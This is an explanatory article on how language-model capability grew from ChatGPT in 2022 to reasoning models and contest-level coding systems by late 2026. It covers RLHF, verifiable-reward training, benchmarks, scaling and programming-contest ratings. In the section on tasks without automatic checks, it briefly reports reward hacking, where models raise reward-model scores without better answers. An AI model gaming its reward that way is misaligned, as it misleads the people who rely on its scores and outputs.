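# From ChatGPT to reasoning models and coding agents: how fast AI capability has risen and how fast it has been put to use

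## What ChatGPT could do in 2022 and how it was made

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Such models could write short pieces of code in 2022, and as of late 2026 they often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Over the same four years, offices and firms have adopted the models more slowly and less evenly than the models have improved.

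### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a computer works through a very large collection of text and compares each prediction with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the correct token. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. To write, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

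*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% of the text came from a filtered crawl of the public web, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia. OpenAI repeated the sources it thought better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the web crawl.

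GPT-3 learned to translate and do arithmetic without separate training in either, because web text contains both and a model that can do them predicts such text better. To use these abilities, users typed in some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and let the model continue the pattern.

More computing lowers the loss along a fairly regular curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) models the loss as *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing used for training and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. A company could therefore estimate the final loss of a very expensive training run before paying for it, though it could not tell from the loss which particular skills would improve.

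### From text predictor to assistant

A program that continues text does not necessarily follow instructions. It could plausibly continue a question with a list of further questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI reused the method for ChatGPT.

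The work began with fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model (OpenAI, 2022). The model still learned by predicting the next token, but the text now showed an assistant answering a user.

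The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The first of its three steps is to collect comparisons. For each prompt, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

Next, the researchers fit a reward model, a second and smaller language model that gives any answer a single score. They train it so that the gap between two scores matches people's choices:

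P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If they are equal, people are as likely to prefer A as B. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance that people prefer A is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of answers without anyone having to read them.

In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores. The algorithm maximizes roughly *r* − β log(π/π₀), where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability the language model now gives to its answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step began. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting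 point. Without it, training tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. The contractors who supplied the training data also did much of the judging, which might have biased the result in InstructGPT's favor, but Ouyang and colleagues found about the same preference among people who hadn't supplied any training data.

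Human preference is only a rough guide to correctness. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. In its launch post, OpenAI said that this stage of training had "no source of truth" and attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, were later trained using automatic checks of their results. RLHF also added little knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Most of the model's ability came from predicting text, and RLHF made that ability easy to use.

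### What the first versions did, and where they failed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". It could answer follow-up questions, draft text, explain code and refuse some requests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that ChatGPT lacked internet access and quoted OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman calling it an "early demo of what's possible".

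In one sample from OpenAI's launch post, a user pastes in a short piece of code and says it does not work as expected. ChatGPT replies that it is hard to identify the problem without more information, then guesses that the program might not be closing a channel, which passes data between parts of the program that run at the same time. The pasted code already has a line that closes it. ChatGPT ends by asking what happens "when you run the code". It could not run the code itself, read the error message and try again, so the user had to do that.

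Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with it. The moderators said the average rate of correct answers was "too low", Vice reported in *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. Willison (2022), a programmer and blogger, reproduced more of their policy, which said that the answers usually looked good and took seconds to produce, but that refuting them required careful reading by an expert, and thousands of them had swamped the volunteers. The moderators did not publish an error rate, so the ban is evidence that the site received many bad answers, but only weak evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong.

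GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI kept its size and training data secret. OpenAI tested it against GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) |
| Advanced Placement calculus (BC), scored 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced Placement English literature, scored 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
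| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode programming puzzles, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode programming puzzles, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The gains are large but uneven. GPT-4's exam results resembled those of a good law graduate, but it failed nearly every hard programming puzzle, and its rating in programming contests stayed in the bottom 5%. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong, "not taking care to double-check work".

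Arithmetic shows why that mattered. Long multiplication of 418 by 365 gives 2,090, 25,080 and 125,400, which add up to 152,570. A model that writes 25,680 on the second line but makes no other mistake will still arrive at 153,170. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of the time on such problems. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers grew longer. When the researchers checked each line of the working, they usually found more errors carried over from an earlier line than new ones.

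If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from an error, a chain of *n* steps comes out right with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. With a 2% error rate, that is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones. They suggested that models of this type might be inherently limited in work with many steps. That conclusion relied on the assumption that models rarely correct their errors, and it has held up poorly because later reasoning models go back over their own working.

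### Benchmarks and two ways they mislead

HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, saturated quickly. Brown and colleagues reported a score of 79.3% for GPT-3 in 2020. Three years later GPT-4 reached 95.3%, close to the human score of 95.6%, which left almost no room for better models to score higher.

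A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. This is hard to avoid when training text comes from the whole web, because people post test questions online. The GPT-3 team tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug in its filter missed some, and retraining would have cost too much. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, got into GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI scored GPT-4's exams both with and without the questions found in the training data, and published the lower score. Such checks catch copied questions better than reworded ones.

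Even a clean, unsaturated benchmark may test something that few customers want. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. About 18% were for classification and question answering, the main tasks in public test sets at the time.

### Capability and deployment

Capability and deployment can change independently. Capability is what a model can do when tested, and deployment is how people and firms use it. Evidence of deployment comes from surveys, usage records or company accounts.

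ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was an advance in deployment more than in capability, since it mostly gave the public a free chat interface to existing technology. The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training early that year, and developers had been able to pay for access to closely related models for months. Expectations inside OpenAI were low, and the public response surprised the staff who had built the chatbot. Willison (2025) cited a Forbes report that the company had decided to shelve it that autumn before changing its mind. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to developers in March 2023, it charged a tenth of the price of its strongest GPT-3 model, as Willison noted at the time, which made many uses worth paying for without any new ability.

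The reverse happened in late 2026. On 5 December, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models that customers could not yet use, according to FORSMILE's Japanese weekly digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

The leading models available to customers in early December 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared all three and ranked Astra first. The list below takes its September 2026 releases from *AI Watch* (The CODEW, 2026) and *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today* (Schoon, 2026), and its November releases from *KI-Wirrwarr* (Schock, 2026).

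- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT method
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT
- 1 March 2023: OpenAI opens ChatGPT's model to developers
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, a reasoning model
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model
- February 2025: Anthropic previews Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code
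- April 2025: OpenAI releases o3
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5
- November 2025: Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5
- By September 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra
- 22 September 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol
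- 18 November 2026: Google releases Gemini 4 Neon
- 5 December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the cryptographic weaknesses

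## How reasoning models are trained and why longer thinking helps

Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The practice began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that existing language models solved more multi-step problems if the prompt included a few worked examples, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step".

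It makes sense that longer thinking helps, because a language model does about the same amount of computing for every token it writes. If it has to give the product of 418 and 365 straight away, it must do the whole multiplication with the computing for a few tokens. If it writes out the long multiplication first, each step is small, and it can read the earlier results when it adds them up.

Prompting can improve a model's reasoning only to a limited extent, because the text models learn from rarely shows how people work through problems. Textbooks, for example, print the finished solution and leave out the false starts. A company can pay people to write out their reasoning in full, but that is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) also argues that a model that copies such examples can't go beyond human ways of reasoning. DeepSeek instead let its model write its own reasoning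 and reinforced the attempts that ended in correct answers.

### Rewards from automatic checks

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the reward model of RLHF with a check that a computer can run. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, or a programming task that comes with tests.
2. It writes a group of answers, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.
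3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the better answers become more likely and the tokens in the worse answers less likely.

"Better" means better than the rest of the group. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, gives each answer an advantage *A*:

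*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the reward for a single answer. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other six, giving each correct answer three times the weight of a wrong one.

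If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The same happens when all eight are right. Training therefore depends on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

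The check covers only the final answer, so a pointless detour in the reasoning is rewarded whenever the answer is correct. Over many answers, this misplaced credit should mostly cancel out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, in large groups of answers, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average if it leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

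DeepSeek also limited how much one update could change a token's probability and, as in RLHF, penalized the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally needs an extra network of similar size to the model to predict the reward. DeepSeek used the group's mean reward instead, which takes almost no extra computation.

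### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. The main mathematics test was the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong US high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The table gives single-attempt scores, including those of DeepSeek's two models.

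| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| MATH (contest problems) | 60% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 77% | 76% | 72% |

(A second table in OpenAI's post puts GPT-4o at 9% on the AIME, which hardly changes the comparison.)

OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning and said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one failed. It did not publish the algorithm. It also showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the raw text, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Much of what outsiders know about this kind of training at large scale therefore comes from DeepSeek, which released its R1 models and described how it trained them in January 2025.

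DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter text predictor without showing it any worked reasoning. The prompt template asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. The model earned equally weighted rewards for getting the answer right and for putting the tags in place. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have graded.

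R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Partway through training, the word "wait" became much more common in its reasoning. In one sample, the model stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

The model may not have developed this strategy by itself, although Guo and colleagues present it that way. They acknowledge that the web pages in the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had probably seen a good deal of step-by-step reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

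R1-Zero was a poor assistant whose written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable example conversations, a small reward for staying in one language, another round of fine-tuning and some training on preferences. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% on AIME, mostly through training with automatic checks, and these additions raised the score only to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how much a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

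### Two scaling relations

OpenAI's o1 post contains two charts of AIME accuracy. In one, accuracy rises with the computing spent on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises with test-time compute, meaning the computing the finished model spends on answering a question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Over the range shown, roughly:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log(computing)

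Each doubling of computing raises accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. Equal gains therefore require ever larger amounts of computing, and the gains must shrink as accuracy nears 100%.

A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all later users, but it pays for test-time compute again with each question. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warns that the charts' training and test-time axes probably cover very different amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The charts don't show that a dollar spent on training buys the same improvement as a dollar spent on test-time compute.

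A trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group gives actual token counts. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained it to work at three levels of effort and tested each level on mathematics contests:

| Effort | Average tokens per answer | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

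Going from low to medium effort uses 3.4 times as many tokens and adds about 22 points on each test. Going from medium to high uses 2.6 times as many tokens as medium but adds less than a point on the AIME, where little room for improvement remained, and about 4 points on the harder HMMT. The high-effort scores may understate how much extra tokens can help. They were slightly below those of the best version from an earlier stage of the same training, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of very long training examples and to interference from training all three levels together.

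Training and test-time compute also work together, because a model has to learn to use a longer token limit. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the same limit of 8,192 tokens before and after reinforcement learning. The model used 3,248 tokens on average before the training and 6,504 afterwards.

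Longer thinking helps partly because the model can catch its own mistakes. The earlier figure of 36% for a chain of 50 steps with a 2% error rate per step assumed that the model never fixes an error. If it fixes four out of five errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.4% and the chain is correct 82% of the time. Checking takes tokens, but far fewer than starting over.

Extra words don't help by themselves, though. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting "Wait" and similar words into the untrained model's answers, but none reproduced the benefit of training. In a small training run reported in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), reinforcement learning halved the number of backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually", yet the model was just as reliable on the problems it finished both before and after training. The model has to reconsider at the right place, and counting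 tokens or "wait"s is only a crude guide to whether it does.

### Longer thinking and repeated sampling

Test-time compute can also go into several separate attempts at the same question. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
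|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated sampling gives a model more attempts at a problem without changing *p*, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another. Longer thinking is meant to raise *p*.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. The small model that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 10% on 120 AIME problems before reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 30% of them. It would have solved 81% if its chance had been 10% on every problem, but it had almost no chance on most and a fair chance on a few.

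Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the correct one. For code, a program can run the tests. For an exam question, a simple method is to take the most common answer, which raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% with 64 attempts and R1-Zero's from 77.9% to 86.7% with 16. This fails when the most common answer is wrong. OpenAI reached 93% by having o1 answer each question 1,000 times and ranking the results with a learned scoring function.

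### Does the training add abilities?

Researchers have debated since 2025 whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it or makes it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They mostly compare a model after RLVR with its base model, the version before RLVR. Their usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

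Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR shifts probability toward solutions the base model already produces and loses some rarer ones.

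To support this, they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. The base model was itself quite likely to write those answers, although the check covered only two problems. They also found that distillation, or fine-tuning a model on the workings of a stronger one, did raise pass@*k* at every *k* they tested. A model can apparently learn new methods from a stronger model more easily than it can discover them.

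Wen and colleagues objected that pass@*k* counts lucky guesses as successes. This is a fair worry with AIME answers, since a program that picks a random number from 0 to 999 has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

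Luck can't be the whole explanation, however. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They saw the same crossover in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Wen and colleagues show that trained models reason correctly more often, but a model can do that without solving any new problems.

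The ProRL project made a different objection, that the training runs behind the skeptical results were too short and too narrow. Its researchers trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported that the set of solvable problems grew. According to Wen and colleagues, they also saw pass@*k* fall in some cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. A small model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after RLVR, yet the base model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each. But when the researchers continued another run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, not counting gains from better formatting.

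Yang looked at 20 published RLVR models, including the second version of ProRL, and split each one's gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit runs out. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus those that the base model solved and the trained one couldn't. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. At higher limits, most of the gain was reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up on resampling or a closer reading.

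Yang's base models were already reasoning models, and many had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, which may have left reinforcement learning with less to add. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from a plain text predictor with 4 billion parameters. RLVR raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. Accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

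The base model could therefore already do most of the mathematics, and it went wrong at a few decisions. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, which fits the finding that RLVR somewhat reduces variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its result deserves less weight because the fall in pass@64, from 66.7% to 63.3%, amounts to one problem on a 30-problem test.

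The advantage formula suggests why reach is so small. A problem that the model never solves produces no reward and no learning, so RLVR cannot learn from the problems that require a new ability. To get around this, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RLVR. They did this three times, with the teacher's solutions introducing new ideas and RLVR training the model to use them reliably. Across five models, pass@256 ended up an average of 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR left it half a point below.

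Nearly all these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by commercial standards. The exception is Ring-Zero, for which Tang and colleagues describe an early "discovery" phase, in which training widened the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase. If larger base models have more correct but rare solutions for training to find, the results on small models could understate what RLVR does for the leading ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes the middle position that RLVR sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence.

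Present evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes models more reliable. Small gains in reliability at each step can make a large difference on long tasks. A model that is 98% reliable per step gets through 500 steps without an error about once in 24,000 attempts, while one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 61% of the time. Measured by pass@*k* with a large enough *k*, the first model could already do the task, but it would fail too often to be useful.

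### Tasks with and without a check

RLVR needs an accurate check that is hard to fool and takes little enough compute to run millions of times. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed tests, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores as possible rewards. Most of these come from mathematics, programming and engineering. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an essay is persuasive or a business plan is wise.

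Developers can still use RLHF for such tasks, but long training against a reward model tends to end in reward hacking, where scores rise but the answers don't improve. DeepSeek encountered this problem and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It said that scaling reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check was an open problem. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some writing and language tasks. The lack of a check is one plausible reason models do worse on open-ended work than on tests with definite answers.

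Some answers are harder to check automatically than others. Tests can check software, but running them on a large program takes time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 was not much better at it than the company's earlier model. In mathematics, as Ring-Zero's training problems got harder, their answers could take several valid forms, so Tang and colleagues had to replace exact matching with a language model that compared each answer with a reference.

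Formal proofs can be checked about as strictly as anything can. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify it. It checks whether every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, but they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Researchers can generate as many attempts as they like and discard those that fail.

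AI progressed very fast in mathematics during 2026. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt put models at "about the level of a contest problem". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes that judgment as obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946. In August OpenAI's models solved ten more open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's Noam Brown regretting that none was among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of those seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with the results fully written in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,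 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that Alpöge steered the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the following day.

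## Programming contests: from novice level to the top of the rankings

A computer can check a contest program, as it can a proof in Lean, but less strictly, because tests cover only some possible inputs. Thousands of skilled people also work on the same contest problems under the same time limit, so contests allow one of the few direct comparisons between models and human experts.

### How a contest works

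Contest problems are short and fully specified. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a typical one from a 21 November 2026 round on Codeforces, a website that runs live contests. Two players each have a set of pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player can pass or use one piece to hit one of the opponent's. The smaller piece leaves the game, or both leave if they are equal. A player with no pieces left loses. The program must read the pieces and print who wins if both sides play perfectly.

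A program that tries every line of play is easy to write but would take far too long with more than a few pieces, so contestants have to find a rule that gives the answer directly. In this problem, the rule compares the largest piece on each side, then the number of pieces of that size, and needs further analysis only if both are tied. The website runs each submitted program on hidden tests with limits on time and memory, so a correct but slow program fails.

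The main contests have different rules. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two student events, and *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes AtCoder's.

- **Codeforces:** Contestants work alone and earn more points for faster solutions. The November round gave 519 people two hours for seven problems.
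- **International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI):** High-school students get three problems on each of two days, with five hours per day. Each problem is worth 100 points, with partial credit for subtasks, and allows 50 submissions. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.
- **International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC):** Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. There is no partial credit. Teams rank by problems solved, then by time, with a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve.
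- **AtCoder World Tour Finals:** Twelve of the world's best programmers meet in Tokyo. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers. The heuristic division has an open-ended problem, and the highest score wins.

### Reading a Codeforces rating

Codeforces gives each contestant a rating based on past results, similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. If one contestant's rating is *d* points above another's, the chance that the first finishes ahead in a contest is

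P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the chance is 1/2. With a lead of 400 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, and with a lead of 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so rising from 800 to 1200 improves a contestant's head-to-head odds as much as rising from 2400 to 2800, although far fewer people do the latter.

### From AlphaCode to o3

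AlphaCode, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022, had an estimated rating of about 1240, near the middle of the field. It generated up to a million programs per problem and used hand-built selection rules to choose ten to submit. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved almost twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile.

GPT-4, a general model that answered without generating and filtering programs in bulk, had a rating of only about 390 in March 2023. Its lower rating shows how much AlphaCode depended on those steps, not that AI had become worse at contests.

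OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers the next two years. GPT-4o, the first model in the table, is the only one that isn't a reasoning model.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, o1 with more training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
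| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

By the formula, o3 would finish ahead of the full o1-ioi system about 95% of the time.

These ratings are estimates from simulated contests. OpenAI used 12 rounds from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data, and counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed every test. It then chose the rating that best fit where the model would have finished. The procedure helped o3 slightly, because human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a round. It also put o3 at a disadvantage. Because a model can work on every problem at once, OpenAI ignored o3's real speed and gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts.

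A Codeforces rating of 2724 would have put o3 among the top 200 active contestants, but well short of the best. The strongest human contestants solved over 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered. Codeforces also rates problems by difficulty, and o3 solved only three of the 24 rated 3000 or higher.

### Hand-built methods and further training

OpenAI made o1-ioi for the 2024 olympiad. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure that its staff had designed:

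1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs per subtask, run the programs on them, and group together programs whose outputs all match.
3. Score each group with a learned scoring function, taking off points for errors on the generated inputs and the public tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

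o1-ioi competed live under the contest's time and submission limits and scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have averaged 156 points. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection procedure couldn't find them within 50 submissions.

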